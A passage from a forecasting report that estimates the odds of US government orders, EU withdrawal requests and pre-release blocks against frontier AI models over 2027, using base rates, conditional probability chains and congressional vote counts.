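Based on the record, the chance of an order is 22% a year over the long period and 78% over the short one. The 22% figure is the better starting point because the short period starts just before the event it counts. More capable models are a reason to raise this estimate, while developers' compliance and the paused releases are reasons to lower it. A range of about 15% to 40% for the 12 months from December 2026 seems defensible, though it rests on judgement.

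The risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over those months. The task force on how the government should handle advanced AI is due to finish by about 12 February 2027, and officials may prefer to wait for its recommendations before intervening publicly again. Pressure to intervene could be greater in the spring if OpenAI and Anthropic have resumed their launches by then. A forecaster should raise the estimate if a developer launches a covered model over officials' objections, and lower it if several Mythos-level models come out without incident.

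An estimate that covers only the federal government would also miss restrictions that come from the states. Lau and colleagues report that Florida is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a court granted Florida's request and a planned release had to wait, that could count as a binding restriction even though no federal official had acted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas in November. Those wins could lead to more such cases, but judges may be reluctant to stop a model before they have heard the evidence.

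Chinese developers are another possible target. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects closer scrutiny of companies that host Chinese models with downloadable weights. Chinese developers would have little opportunity to negotiate privately, so compliance might not avert an order as it does for American companies.

### A first EU withdrawal

The European Union's record is too short to help much, because it rules out only very high rates of withdrawal requests. The Commission gained its power to request a withdrawal on 2 August 2026 and had not used it four months later. Even at an average rate of 0.75 requests per month, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none in that time.

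It makes more sense to estimate the steps separately. In the ordinary procedure, someone has to find a serious risk in a model that Europeans can use. The AI Office must then open a formal case, and the developer must fail to resolve it by fixing the model or offering commitments. Each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. With cautious guesses of 50%, 30% and 20% for the next 12 months, the chance of a withdrawal is

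$$0.5 \times 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.03$$

or 3%. More generous guesses of 80%, 50% and 40% give 16%. The third step probably matters most. A developer that faces a large fine has a strong reason to settle.

An American order could make a European one less likely. If the US government ordered a model offline and the developer switched it off worldwide, as Anthropic did in June, the Commission would have nothing left to withdraw. The same would be true if a request limited a model to a few American partners. Europe is more likely to act first on risks that don't concern the US government, such as a model's use in manipulating voters or its violation of fundamental rights.

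A withdrawal is also more likely if the developer ignores the AI Office. The large American companies have staff in Brussels and a lot of revenue to lose in Europe. A small company with neither might not answer, and the Commission could then order its model withdrawn as a warning to others, without cutting many Europeans off from a model they use.

### A first block before release under an AI safety law

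A block before release is the hardest of these events to bring about, because a law allowing it has to exist first. In the EU, the Commission could try an interim order, but it would need early evidence that a model few outsiders had seen broke the rules. A block before release is therefore probably less likely in 2027 than an EU order to withdraw a model.

In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law before officials could refuse a release. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, has since outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in place.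 The changes to the bill reported so far would add more disclosure and audits but no power to block a model, so passing it would not let officials refuse a release.

Support for a stronger law is growing. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan interest in proposals such as mandatory kill switches, but warns that divided government makes any law uncertain.

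The new Congress will have at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. A federal power to block releases is unlikely before Trump's term ends in January 2029, unless he changes his mind or a disaster persuades Republican senators to support it.

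A state could issue an order sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships and gained full control of six more states in November, but California and New York, both with Democratic governors, have already rejected or removed bans on releasing dangerous models. Even if a state passed such a ban in 2027, it might not take effect until 2028, and an order would then come only if a developer tried to release a model that the state was willing to block.

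The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is a useful check on this reasoning. For a restriction on a first public release, its median expert's forecasts of 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030 imply a rate between those dates of

$$\frac{-\ln(0.50/0.75)}{24} \approx 0.017$$

per month, or about 18% a year if no such restriction has come by then. The panel's question doesn't require an AI safety law, so a letter under export law that stopped a launch could settle it. For the US, UK and EU, which the question covers, the chance of a block under a safety law must be lower than that.
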